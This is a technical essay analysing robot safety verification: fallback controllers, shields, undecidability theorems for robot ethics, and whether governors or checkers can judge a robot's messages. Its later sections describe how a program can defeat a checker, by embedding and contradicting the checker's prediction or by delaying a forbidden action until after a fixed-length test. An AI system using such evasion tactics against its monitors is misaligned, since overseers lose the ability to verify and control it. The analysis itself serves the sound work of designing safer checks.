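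The switch must act slightly earlier than this, because it cannot act again until the next cycle. It therefore checks whether the simple controller could still stop the robot in time if it took over one cycle from now. The extra cycle adds 0.15 metres, so the simple controller must take over when the gap falls below 1.725 metres. (We assume that 1.5 metres per second is the robot's top speed, so the planner cannot make it go any faster.) If the gap is 1.70 metres at the next check, the simple controller takes over and the robot stops 12.5 centimetres from the visitor.

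This works only if the visitor stands still. If visitors may walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the switch has to add the distance they cover before it stops:

| Robot's speed (metres per second) | Handover distance, visitor standing | Handover distance, visitor approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 m | 1.68 m |
| 1.0 | 0.90 m | 3.00 m |
| 1.5 | 1.73 m | 4.58 m |
| 2.0 | 2.80 m | 6.40 m |

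The table also shows that the robot can never go faster than 1 metre per second without triggering the fallback if there is always someone within three metres who might walk towards it. Better brakes or a shorter delay would raise this limit, but a better planner would not.

Once the visitors have gone, the switch can return control to the planner. It should wait until the gap is well above the handover distance, or control may pass back and forth every few cycles.

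Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, writes that safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with today's aircraft autopilots. He adds that current practice covers only deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings, so it does not support certifying robots that learn and work among people. Human operators are also slow to respond. If a remote operator takes five seconds, the delivery robot travels 7.5 metres before it begins to brake, and the handover distance for a standing visitor rises to 8.6 metres.

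The operator's connection can also fail. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* warns that an unmanned aircraft that loses its link to the ground could in the worst case become an "uncontrolled missile", and concludes that the aircraft needs an onboard fallback system. Such a system is much harder to build for an aircraft than for the delivery robot, because standing still in a corridor is nearly always safe, whereas an aircraft's fallback controller has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land.

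### A shield that leaves the planner free

When a fallback controller takes over, the planner loses all its options, including those that were still safe. A shield removes only the unsafe ones. Engineers compute it in advance from a finite model of the robot and everything its surroundings might do:

1. Mark every state in which the robot is violating the property.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
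3. Repeat step 2 until no new states qualify.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly those actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it. If the robot starts in an unmarked state and takes only allowed actions, it will never violate the property.

Dividing the corridor into squares shows the difference from a governor that looks one step ahead. In each step, the robot can keep its speed or change it by one, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. Its top speed is three. Suppose it is moving at speed two, with five free squares between it and a group of visitors standing still.

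If the robot speeds up to three, two free squares remain and nobody has been hurt, so a governor that looks one step ahead would allow it. But the robot must then move at least two squares, which leaves none, and at least one more in the next step, which takes it into the visitors. The computation marks the state "speed three, two free squares" in its second round. The shield therefore forbids speeding up, but the planner can still keep the robot's speed or reduce it. Efficiency plays no part in what the shield allows.

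A shield also helps when more than one action can fulfil a duty. Winfield and colleagues imagine someone who sees a child about to walk into a hole in the pavement while absorbed in her phone. Suppose a robot sees two such children on opposite sides, each five seconds from a hole, and needs four seconds to reach either. It can save only one, and we would accept either rescue.

The robot sets off to the left. After one second, it is three seconds from the left-hand child and five from the right-hand child, and four seconds remain. Going right was acceptable at the start, but turning right now would save neither child. A robot that rescores its options every second could easily do this, because the two rescues have almost the same value and a small error in the readings can reverse their order. The 0.2 threshold in Vanderelst and Winfield's design would not prevent this, since it compares the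 best option with the worst, and both rescues are much better than doing nothing.

A shield for "reaches at least one child within five seconds" would include the remaining time in each state. It would allow both directions at first, but only left once the robot has moved left for one second. The robot may choose its first direction arbitrarily, but it must then keep going that way.

Shields depend on a suitable model. Ray notes that they assume a finite description of the situation and a condition that the shield can check without error. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of visitors. A corridor of 100 squares with four speeds and one visitor has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 states. With five visitors, it has 4 × 10¹², so an engineer would have to simplify the model, perhaps by tracking only the nearest person. To remain safe, the simplified model has to assume the worst about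 the others, so the shield will forbid some harmless actions.

### Robots that are correct by construction

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann recommend that engineers start with the property and build the program using only methods that guarantee it, rather than write a program first and then check whether it satisfies the property.

One option is to allow only programs that a computer can check completely. Software can easily examine every state of a decision program with 20 bits of memory, but 20 bits cannot store a map of the hospital. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* makes a similar point about robots that choose from a prescribed set of decisions. Engineers can verify that such a robot stays within its limits, test it in a range of scenarios and monitor it at work. If a robot makes its own decisions, they can verify that it always *tries* to decide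 correctly, but they can never guarantee how a decision will affect the world.

Pérez-Acle gives a general condition for limiting programs in this way. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may admit or reject the remaining safe programs, so it does not have to classify every program. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier works on this principle. It admits an extension to the operating system only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

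Such a list can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried a very crude one on small finite machines, admitting only those that contained no forbidden action. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better lists would exclude fewer safe programs, since a delivery robot whose program contains the command to drive forward may never use it to push anyone.

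Another option is proof-carrying code, which Schneider discusses as an alternative to monitoring. The supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. Englert and colleagues recommended this arrangement to manufacturers of intelligent machines. At first, programmers had to write the proofs by hand, but compilers can now produce them for some policies. The burden falls on the supplier, who must write a provably safe program.

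Some rules that depend on earlier steps can be guaranteed before the robot runs. For example, the delivery robot must wait until the way has been clear for two seconds. This rule depends on the previous 20 cycles, but a programmer can build the wait into the program and prove that it always happens. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) states that a policy whose violation depends on earlier steps can only be enforced at runtime. That claim is too strong for the delivery robot, but it is more plausible for an agent whose program nobody can analyse.

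Supervision and construction can also be combined. If a manufacturer installs a shield in every robot, as the last stage commands pass through before reaching the motors, an inspector can approve a robot by checking that the shield is present, correct and impossible to bypass. She does not have to understand the planner, which may be a neural network or contain a Turing machine.

A manufacturer that adds a shield gives up no acceptable behaviour, at least in theory. This holds if the shield's model is exact, meaning that anything the model allows the surroundings to do could really happen. The shield then blocks an action only if the surroundings could afterwards force a violation. A robot that satisfies the property in all its possible runs never proposes such an action, because one of those runs would then contain the violation, so the shield never changes its behaviour. The inspector's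 test rejects every safe program without a shield, but each of these has a shielded version that behaves identically.

In practice, the shield uses part of each cycle, engineers can build it only for properties and surroundings they can model, and a cautious model makes the robot slower than it needs to be. The delivery robot, for example, might cross a crowded ward at 1 metre per second when a porter who knew the patients would walk faster.

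## How the definition of "non-trivial" decides the result

The theorems that rule out verifying non-trivial properties from a robot's program use four different definitions of "non-trivial". Some robots keep to a speed limit, return to their charger and make their deliveries, and others do not. Even so, the delivery requirement is non-trivial under only some of the definitions, so the theorems do not all apply to it.

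### Four definitions side by side

In the row about messages, P is a condition on a single message rather than on a robot's runs.

| Definition | P is non-trivial if | What the proof takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, 1953 | at least one set that a program can list has P, and at least one lacks it | At least one set on each side |
| Robots, 2021 | some program ρ always satisfies P on some robot, and replacing its action sections at the start of a later cycle leaves a valid program that keeps running but violates P in situations that have non-zero probability | Conduct to switch to when the simulated machine halts |
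| Messages, 2021 | for at least one listed situation Z, there are two meaningful instructions, depending only on Z, such that one always satisfies P and the other always violates it, for all senders and receivers in all states | Two messages of known status, so that the robot can contradict the module |
| Robots, 2022 | at least one robot satisfies P, and at least one does not | A working robot whose status differs from that of the idle robots |

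Rice counts only two properties as trivial, the one that every listable set has and the one that none has. His proof is roughly this. Suppose that at least one listable set has a property P, and that a procedure can confirm P for every set that has it. The procedure must confirm P after a program has listed only finitely many numbers, and the program may go on to list any others. So every listable set that contains those numbers must also have P, including the set of all whole numbers. If P were decidable, another procedure could confirm that a set lacks P. If at least one set lacks P, the same reasoning shows that the set of all whole numbers lacks it, which is a contradiction.

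The 2021 definition for robots requires much more than one robot that satisfies the property and one that violates it. The replacement may change some or all of the robot's actions, but not its sensing or planning. For the proof to work, a violation must still be possible no matter when the replacement happens, because nobody controls when the simulated machine halts.

The definition for messages also requires one acceptable instruction and one unacceptable instruction that work for every pair of robots, rather than different ones for each pair. This lets the engineer who writes the contrary program put them in as constants.

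The 2022 definition is the easiest to meet and the closest to Rice's, but it is too weak on its own to support the theorem.

### Why robots need a regularity condition

In the usual proof of Rice's theorem, a program waits for another program to finish before it lists a set. The wait could last a thousand years without changing the set.

A robot's delay does leave a trace. If the delivery robot idles for 20 minutes while it simulates a Turing machine, its run begins with 12,000 idle cycles, and these might change whether the run satisfies P. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore require P to be regular, which means that it meets two conditions:

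- **Idle starts.** If a run violates P, it still violates P when any finite idle period comes before it.
- **Idle endings.** If a run in which the robot only ever idles violates P, it still violates P when any finite period of activity comes before it.

Both conditions are about violations. Neither requires a run that satisfies P to go on satisfying it after a delay.

Without these conditions, the theorem would be false. For example, the requirement that the robot's first command is to stand still breaks the condition on idle starts, because a robot that starts by driving off violates the requirement, but adding one idle cycle at the beginning makes it comply. The requirement that the robot flashes its warning light within one second of start-up breaks the condition on idle endings, because a robot that idles forever violates the requirement, but a robot that flashes the light and then idles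 forever does not.

Some robots satisfy these requirements and others do not, and we can decide which from the program. If the sensors can report four situations, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of readings in the first second. A computer can run the program on all of them and check when the light flashes.

Rice's theorem fails for some ordinary programs for a similar reason. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) points out that it is false for primitive recursive functions, which we can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs always return a value, so we can decide any property that depends only on their value at 0 by running them once on input 0.

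Many other questions about these functions remain undecidable, such as whether a function returns the same value for every input. If it doesn't, testing inputs one by one will eventually produce two different values, but no finite number of equal values shows that it does. The question is harder for programs that may run for ever. Because such a program may never return anything, no procedure can confirm every yes answer, and none can confirm every no answer.

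For programs that always respond, a finite beginning of a run does not always settle a decidable property. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* contains a construction that we can adapt to robots to show this. We number all valid robot programs from 0 upwards and call a run *simple* if, for every n, at least one of the programs numbered up to n + 1,000 would have given the same first n outputs in response to the same inputs. The requirement that all of a robot's runs are simple is then an example of such a property.

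This requirement covers the whole of an infinite run, but we can decide whether a robot satisfies it. Suppose the robot has program number 5,000. That program reproduces its own runs, so the requirement cannot fail for any n from 4,000 upwards, which leaves finitely many values of n and finitely many input sequences to check. Some robots fail the requirement. For any ten inputs, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible output sequences, but only 1,011 programs have numbers up to 1,010, so some robot will produce a sequence that none of those programs produces. Since the requirement is decidable and some robots satisfy it while others don't, the 2022 theorem implies that it is not regular.

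"Regular" has a different meaning in automata theory. Aceto and colleagues, for instance, use it for properties that finite-state machines can describe. The warning-light requirement is regular in this sense but not in the 2022 sense.

### The definitions applied to the delivery robot

The next table applies the definitions to requirements on the delivery robot's own conduct, so it leaves out the definition for messages. As in the halting-based proofs, we assume that robots have unlimited memory. We also assume that nobody blocks the robot's way for ever.

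| Requirement | Non-trivial (2022)? | Regular? | Non-trivial for robots (2021)? | Decidable from the program? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never commands more than 1 m/s when the sensors report a person nearby | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visits the charger infinitely often | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delivers something at some point | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Flashes its light within one second of start-up | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
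| Produces an output in every cycle | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never pushes a person in the blocked corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, if every robot has a bumper that cuts the power before contact | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The speed limit is regular because an idle robot never breaks it, and a robot that idles first and then breaks it has still broken it. It is also non-trivial by the 2021 definition for robots, because we can take a program that slows down near people and, at any moment, replace "slow down" with "keep going at 1.5 metres per second".

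Visiting the charger infinitely often is regular because a finite period at the start of a run cannot change whether the number of visits is infinite. But the requirement is non-trivial only because we assume that visitors cannot block the corridor for ever. If they could, every robot that starts away from the charger would have a possible run in which it never gets there. No such robot would satisfy the requirement, so a checker could reject them all without reading their programs. Whether a property is non-trivial can therefore depend on the surroundings as well as on the robots.

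"Produces an output in every cycle" is trivial because Wiedermann and van Leeuwen count "nil" as an output, so even a cycle that overruns its limit satisfies it. Their model also assumes that the control computer never crashes. Real control computers do crash, and a robot that sends no command while rolling towards someone is dangerous, so the requirement matters in a hospital.

The last two rows apply the same requirement to different robots. For the robots with bumpers, the requirement still forbids a behaviour we can describe, but no robot in that group can perform it.

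### A delivery can be undecidable without being regular

The 2022 theorem does not cover the requirement "delivers something at some point", because this requirement does not meet the theorem's condition on idle endings. The 2021 theorem about robots does not cover it either, because a program that satisfies the requirement eventually makes a delivery, and replacing its actions after that cannot produce a violation.

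The requirement that a robot deliver something is still undecidable from its program. A robot can be programmed to simulate a Turing machine and then, if the machine halts, run a program that always delivers. This robot delivers something if and only if the machine halts, so deciding the requirement for every program would solve the halting problem.

The 2022 proof instead pre-empts the working robot when idling violates the property. That fails here because the machine might halt after the delivery. Postponing the delivery works because it still counts if it is late.

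The same argument shows that any property P is undecidable from the program, whether or not P is regular, if idling violates P, at least one robot satisfies P, and any run that satisfies P still does so after a finite idle period. The warning-light requirement does not meet the last condition, because a two-second wait would make the flash too late, so it can be decidable even though the delivery requirement is not.

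A regular property is decidable if and only if it is trivial, but a non-trivial property that is not regular may be decidable or undecidable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states Rice's theorem as the same equivalence, without a condition such as regularity, and applies it to questions such as whether an "intelligent moral machine" could compute a given function. Rice's theorem needs no extra condition because it is about all partial computable functions, including those whose programs sometimes run for ever. For robots that respond in every cycle, the equivalence would be false without regularity, as the warning light example shows.

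### Several acceptable messages are not enough

Return to the two robots in the blocked corridor and the rule against telling another robot to push a person. Suppose there is now room to pass on both sides. Whether the rule is non-trivial for this situation depends on which messages are available:

| Meaningful messages | Satisfy the rule | Violate the rule | Non-trivial for this situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
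| "Pass left", "pass right", "wait" | 3 | 0 | No |
| "Pass left", "pass right", "wait", "keep going" | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| "Wait", "keep going" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "Keep going", "speed up" | 0 | 2 | No |

The three messages in the top row have different consequences. Passing left might take longer, and waiting might make the medicine late. But a module that always answers yes is right about all three. The contrary robot cannot make this module wrong, because it would have to respond to yes with a message that violates the rule, and none of the three does. Similarly, a module that always answers no is right about every message in the bottom row.

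Adding "keep going" to the top row makes the rule non-trivial, even though most messages are still acceptable. A rule is non-trivial whenever at least one message is acceptable and at least one is not.

Each of the two messages must also be either acceptable for every receiver or unacceptable for every receiver. Suppose some delivery robots are so wide that passing left would push a visitor against the wall. "Pass left" is then acceptable for a narrow robot but not for a wide one, so it cannot be either of the two messages in the definition. "Wait" and "keep going" can be used because waiting is acceptable for every robot here and keeping going is acceptable for none.

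### Non-triviality is sufficient but not necessary

Sometimes every available message depends on the receiver, and the definition for messages then fails to cover a property that no module can judge. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow junction, which is on the list of exceptional situations. The hospital's rule is that robots with emergency loads go first and all others wait. One robot can tell the other "go first" or "wait":

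| Receiver's load | "Go first" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Blood for an operation | Satisfies the rule | Violates the rule |
| Laundry | Violates the rule | Satisfies the rule |

Neither message satisfies the rule for all receivers, so the rule does not count as non-trivial for this situation under the 2021 definition. The proof still works with only a small change. In the model, the sender can read the receiver's internal state, including its load, so it can determine which message is right for this receiver. It runs the module on the receiver's program, as before, and then sends whichever message contradicts the answer. When the receiver has the same program as the sender, the module's answer about that program is wrong.

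The change stays within the model's rules for listed situations, because the sender uses only the receiver's program, state and situation.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they think modules probably also fail in many other kinds of circumstances. The junction is one such circumstance.

They also argue in the other direction that if an observer has a module that is always right, the property must be trivial in some circumstances. They mean that, for every listed situation, there are some robots X and Y for which all the meaningful instructions X could send to Y have the same status. But this does not follow from their definition. At the junction, the rule fails to meet the definition, yet every receiver has one right message and one wrong one. They mistake "no pair of messages works for all robots" for "for some robots, no pair of messages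 works". The junction is not a counterexample to their conclusion, since no module is always right there either, but it shows that the conclusion needs a different argument.

### Is an illegal chess move a meaningful option?

The definition for messages requires both instructions to be meaningful. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say only that the instructions should be meaningful to the observer, and that no more precision is needed. The proof does work for any two instructions of the right kind, but whether a particular rule is non-trivial may depend entirely on whether the forbidden option counts as meaningful.

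The paper's own example of well-designed rules, chess, shows how the result depends on the definition of "non-trivial". If two programs play on a website that accepts only legal moves, White's first move must be one of 20. All 20 satisfy "makes only legal moves", so the property is trivial.

Now suppose that a robot arm plays the same game on a wooden board, where it can make illegal moves that the website would block. On the first turn, it could move any of White's 16 pieces to any of the 63 other squares, which gives 1,008 possibilities, but only 20 are legal. If another robot can instruct the arm, the property "tells others only to make legal moves" is non-trivial as soon as the list of situations includes this one.

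Almost any rule would become trivial if we refused to count violations as options. We could say that moving a rook diagonally isn't a chess move, so it isn't a meaningful option for a chess player. This would rescue the example, but by the same reasoning, pushing a visitor isn't a way of delivering medicine, and telling another robot to push one isn't a meaningful instruction between delivery robots. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann do count violations elsewhere. When they argue that legality is non-trivial, their unacceptable message is an incitement to do something illegal.

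Their other example of a good rule has the same problem. It settles the trolley problem by always giving preference to the passengers' survival. Suppose the passengers survive if the vehicle goes left and die if it goes right. The rule makes going left acceptable and going right unacceptable, but the vehicle can still go either way, and another robot can still tell it to go right. The rule meets the definition of non-trivial because it accepts one option and rejects the other, whereas a rule that accepted both would be trivial.

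### How to write rules for robots

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that ethical laws for robots must not allow "meaningful alternative opinions", and describe this as an immediate consequence of their definition. But their proof does not depend on moral disagreement, so this is not an immediate consequence if "opinions" means opinions about what is right.

If "opinions" instead means the options open to a robot, the advice does follow, but it is mostly advice to engineers, because a legislator can forbid pushing but making it impossible requires changing the robot or its surroundings.

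Clear rules are still useful because a robot has to evaluate them before it acts, a reason that has little to do with the theorem. Prakken (2017) points out that legal software has often dealt with the status of past behaviour, whereas an autonomous system has to determine the legal status of its own future actions. A court can spend weeks deciding whether someone drove with reasonable care, but the delivery robot has to choose its next motor command within 100 milliseconds. "Takes reasonable care near people" is of little use to it until someone translates the phrase into conditions that its software can evaluate, such as a maximum speed of 1 metre per second within two metres of a person.

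Such a translation always loses some of the meaning. A robot moving at 0.9 metres per second may be too fast for a child who has just fallen over, and one moving at 1.1 may be safe beside a nurse who has seen it approaching. But the hospital can discuss, test and change the number, and the engineers can write a monitor for it.

Some questions may have no clear rule. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. A legislator who followed van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's advice literally would still have to settle these dilemmas, for instance by specifying which of two children a robot should save when it can save only one.

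The law would be better if it said only that the robot must save at least one of the children. This is definite, although people may disagree about which child to save. It is also easier to follow, since the robot may choose whichever rescue is more likely to succeed. In general, a rule for robots should be precise about what is unacceptable, but can leave open the choice among acceptable actions.

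If even a rare violation would be intolerable, the hospital can make violations impossible, as the chess website does. If it fits motors that cannot drive the robot faster than 1 metre per second, the speed limit near people becomes trivial, and nobody needs to inspect the planner to verify it. But a 300-metre trip through empty corridors then takes five minutes instead of three minutes and 20 seconds.

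## Whether the checker must predict the action or can inspect it

A robot whose motors cannot drive it faster than 1 metre per second needs no checker to enforce that speed limit, but a robot can still break most rules. For those rules, a lot depends on whether the checker runs before or after the planner chooses an action. The P-module in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem about messages must answer from the robots' programs and the receiver's state and situation, without seeing the message itself. A component between the planner and the transmitter could instead read the message before it is sent.

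### Reading the message

In the 2021 model, a robot computes its instruction in the planning part of each cycle and sends it in the acting part. The observer, who can tap the robots' control units, could read the finished instruction before the robot sends it, but the module has to predict which option the robot will choose. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves locate the difficulty in this prediction.

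Suppose we replace the module with an inspector that reads the finished instruction. In the blocked corridor, "wait" always satisfies the rule and "keep going" always violates it, so the inspector needs only a two-row table. When the contrary robot meets another of its kind, the inspector correctly returns no if the robot chooses "keep going" and yes if it chooses "wait".

Letting the robot consult the inspector as well does no harm. The robot can find out that "keep going" violates the rule and that "wait" doesn't, but it can't make either answer false, because neither depends on what it does next. It could falsify the P-module's answer only because that answer was about the robot's own choice.

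The inspector must read the instruction at a point after which the robot can't change it. If it reads the instruction 60 milliseconds into the cycle and the robot transmits 40 milliseconds later, the robot could replace "wait" with "keep going" in between. Engineers can prevent this by giving the robot no transmitter of its own, so that it has to pass the message to the inspector, which sends the exact copy it checked.

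### Do the theorems rule out governors?

The 2021 report bases its conclusion about ethical governors on Corollary 3, which is about modules that predict. Arkin's governor evaluates an action that the planner has already proposed, so the corollary does not apply to it.

The theorems in the 2022 paper do not apply either, because they are about whether all the runs of a given robot satisfy a property, and a governor doesn't need to determine this. A governor that replaces every "keep going" with "wait" does so whether the planner is harmless, was written to contradict a module, or is waiting for a Turing machine to halt. Pérez-Acle likewise notes that a runtime monitor changes the run and does not classify the original program.

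The 2021 wording is easier to defend because it only requires a governor to verify interactions, and no procedure that robots can also call will verify every interaction correctly. The proofs do not support the stronger claim that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen made in 2022, about governors that keep robots from acting unethically while they operate. Web searches for the two papers' titles found no published reply to either, so this claim seems not to have been publicly debated.

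### When the rule is about consequences

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann could best reply that two messages of known status are an unusually easy case. A hospital may care less about what robots tell each other than about what happens next. Suppose its rule is "send no message that leads to anyone being pushed", and the robot behind is about to send "proceed as planned". An inspector cannot determine from the message alone whether it is acceptable, because that depends on what the robot in front is planning. The inspector therefore still has to predict what the receiver will do.

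The contradiction can then return. Suppose an inspector could always make this prediction and robots could run it. An engineer programs the robot in front so that, when it receives "proceed as planned", it runs the inspector to predict whether sending that message to a robot with this program, in this state and situation, leads to a push. The robot pushes if the inspector returns no and waits if it returns yes, so either answer is wrong.

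The guard robot that Englert and colleagues describe has a similar problem without any such trick. A governor can read the proposed action "release", but it can't judge the action without knowing whether the engineer's railway software will ever send a train onto the closed track. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call this a somewhat special problem, but it supports their view of governors better than their theorem does.

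So the reply is correct for rules about distant consequences, and no governor can apply every such rule without error, but this does not show that governors fail in general. The theorem the reply is meant to defend is about a different kind of rule. In the case van Leeuwen and Wiedermann consider, they say that the sender's action determines whether the interaction is ethical, not the receiver's response.

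The hospital can also fit a governor to the robot in front. However that robot reasons about the messages it receives, it must send a command to its motors before it can push, and its own governor can block that command. Nobody then has to predict how the robot will respond to a message.

The hospital can't fit a governor to some receivers, such as visitors, another company's robots or the software of a railway switch. The sender's governor can instead assume that messages to these receivers will cause harm. For example, it might allow "proceed as planned" only to robots on an approved list, which requires no prediction but blocks many harmless messages. The guard robot can't use this approach, because keeping an innocent engineer locked up is also wrong.

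A governor that predicts consequences needs a model of its surroundings. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) discusses a similar problem for formal verification. The model of the environment is necessarily incomplete, and the verification is correct if the actual environment matches it. Suppose the delivery robot's governor assumes a braking distance of 1.125 metres at full speed. If someone has just mopped the floor and the brakes are only half as effective, the robot needs 2.25 metres, and a stop command that the governor considers early enough will come too late. In a hospital, this kind of mismatch is probably a much more common reason for a governor to fail than the limits of computability.

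### Keeping the module away from the robots

Inspection may come too late for some purposes. An observer who wants to know what a robot will send before she lets it into the corridor needs a prediction. The theorem about messages applies to her only if the robots can get the module's answers. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann write that nothing prevents a robot from using the module in its own decisions, but in practice several things might.

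Keeping the module secret does not refute the theorem if the module is an algorithm that a robot can run, because some valid robot program contains a copy of it, even if no one has written that program.

But secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will build that robot. If the module is 1,000 bytes long, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length. An engineer who knew nothing about the module would be very unlikely to write it, or another program that gives the same answers, by accident.

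Secrecy matters more if the module is not an algorithm, because then no program can contain a copy of it. The proof fails if only the observer can connect to such a module, though it is doubtful that such a module could exist.

A robot built to defeat one module may not defeat another. Suppose two companies sell modules, and an engineer builds a robot to defeat the first company's. The second company's module might run that robot's program, including the embedded copy of the first module, and correctly predict the message. A hospital that buys both modules still needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. The two modules and the rule together form a third module, which another robot can defeat.

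### A faster or larger checker

The contrary robot must contain a copy of the module, run the copy, and send its message before the cycle ends. An observer with a faster computer therefore has an advantage.

Suppose the robots that exchange messages can run only a fixed number of instructions per cycle, as in the 2022 model. A module can then run the sender's program up to that limit to get the message. If the program overruns, the module reports that the sender sends nothing. As long as the module can judge any message it is given, it is right about every robot that obeys the limit. A robot that tried to run this module on itself would overrun and send nothing, as the module predicts.

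Suppose the robot takes 60 milliseconds to plan, the simulation needs two steps for each step the robot takes, and the observer's computer is ten times as fast as the robot's. The observer has her prediction after 12 milliseconds, 48 milliseconds before the robot has its message. On the robot's own computer, the simulation would take 120 milliseconds, longer than the whole cycle.

Corollary 2 of the 2021 report, which covers robots with unlimited memory, seems to rule out such a module when cycles have no fixed limit. But when a contrary robot built around a plain simulator meets another of its kind, the simulator has to simulate its own call endlessly. The robot therefore never finishes its cycle, so it is not a valid robot under the model.

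The simulator is therefore not wrong about any valid robot. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof assumes that the new program is valid because the module always answers, but the simulator has to answer only about valid programs. So the corollary holds only for modules that a robot can call and still finish its cycle. Their main theorem is less exposed to this problem because it covers modules that a robot can feasibly run.

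The checker's speed is much less useful when the question is about everything a robot will ever do. A robot that must send a message this cycle has only this cycle to work out the checker's prediction, but one programmed to break a rule at some point can simulate the checker gradually, over years if necessary, and then break the rule.

For the same reason, an inspector who tests a robot interactively may gain little by hiding her verdict. In the 2022 paper's proof, the robot sees the verdict and then acts against it. But if her method is an algorithm and the robot has enough memory, it can work out the verdict without being told. It stands still while it computes what her method would conclude about its program if it stood still throughout the test. It then starts to push people if the verdict is yes, and stands still for ever if the verdict is no. To prevent this, she would need a method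 that is not an algorithm, or one that requires more memory than the robot has.

### Allowing "don't know"

The P-module must return yes or no for every robot. Without this requirement, it is easy to write a module that never makes a mistake. For example, it could run the sender's program for at most 50 million instructions, check any message produced by then, and otherwise return "don't know".

A contrary robot that contains this module and uses it to check another robot of its kind gets the answer "don't know", because the simulation runs out of instructions. If the robot treats that as a no, it sends "wait". The module has then failed to approve a harmless message, but its answer was not false.

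Another engineer could write a robot that sends "keep going" whenever the module returns "don't know". The module still makes no mistake, but the robot's message instructs another robot to push someone. Allowing "don't know" therefore doesn't protect visitors unless the hospital also decides what should happen after that answer. The hospital could hold any message the module cannot predict until an inspector has read it.

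Pérez-Acle proves that a cautious program checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. If it missed only a finite number, someone could add them by hand to the list of programs it approves. The checker would then approve every safe program and no unsafe ones, which is impossible. But the safe programs it misses can still be a tiny proportion of those that people use.

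Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. Methods that gave a verdict only when the evidence was conclusive certified 98.2% of the programs for safety and were never wrong. When the question was whether a program leaks a secret, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. The share of programs that such cautious methods leave uncertified therefore depends heavily on the property, and it may be higher for longer programs.

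### Tossing a coin

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's theorem covers only deterministic modules. Suppose instead that a module returns yes with probability p, independently on each call. A short calculation, which is not theirs, shows that the module is right about a contrary robot meeting another contrary robot with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

A robot can do better still by making many calls and contradicting the majority:

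| Probability that the module returns yes | Observer is right if the robot makes one call | Observer is right if the robot contradicts the majority of many calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 42% | about 30% |
| 0.9 | 18% | about 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The more consistently the module answers, the more often it is wrong. It does best when it answers by tossing a fair coin, which the observer could do without a module.

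To be right even half the time against a contrary program, a checker needs coin tosses that the robot cannot reproduce. One of the eight checkers that Pérez-Acle tested against contrary programs decided by tossing a coin, and it was wrong at all eight deadlines. With independent tosses, this would happen 1 time in 256. The experiments used fixed seeds for their random numbers, so the contrary program could presumably obtain the same toss as the checker and contradict it every time.

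Randomness does not help to judge whole programs either. Suppose a randomised checker were right about every program with probability at least two thirds. Pérez-Acle shows how to turn it into a deterministic checker that is always right. The deterministic checker runs the randomised one on every possible sequence of coin tosses, first for one toss, then for two, and so on, and returns the first answer that more than half of the sequences produce. This is impractical, since 30 tosses require about a billion runs. But it implies that if no deterministic checker can be right about every program, no randomised checker can be right about every program with probability at least two thirds.

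### The robot in the proof and the robots in use

The theorem about messages provides only one robot that a given module misjudges, and a hospital might never buy a robot like it. An ordinary delivery robot chooses its messages based on its map, load and sensors. Its designers have no reason to make it consult a module's prediction of its next action and then do the opposite.

A test that runs programs for a fixed number of steps can be reliable for programs written without the test in mind but useless against one designed to evade it. Among the 483,641 short programs, every program that performed the forbidden action had done so by step 6, so a test of eight steps made no mistakes about safety. But Pérez-Acle also describes a program that counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3. With d = 1,000, that is step 2,003, and a programmer who knows the test's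 length can choose d so that the action happens after the test ends.

A trained neural network that classifies programs as safe or unsafe must likewise misclassify or abstain on some program of roughly its own size. A hospital cannot use this result to estimate how often the network will be wrong about delivery robots.

Measuring that would take a random sample of the robot programs in use and an independent way to establish what each robot sends. If a module misjudged 1% of those programs, the probability that it would judge all 300 randomly chosen programs correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 programs would therefore be fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

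An engineer could also test whether a robot reacts to the module by putting the robot in the same situation twice, intercepting its calls to the module, and returning yes the first time and no the second. If the robot sends the same message both times, it is not contradicting the answers it receives. This test would miss a robot that carries a private copy of the module, so she would also have to search the robot's program for a copy.

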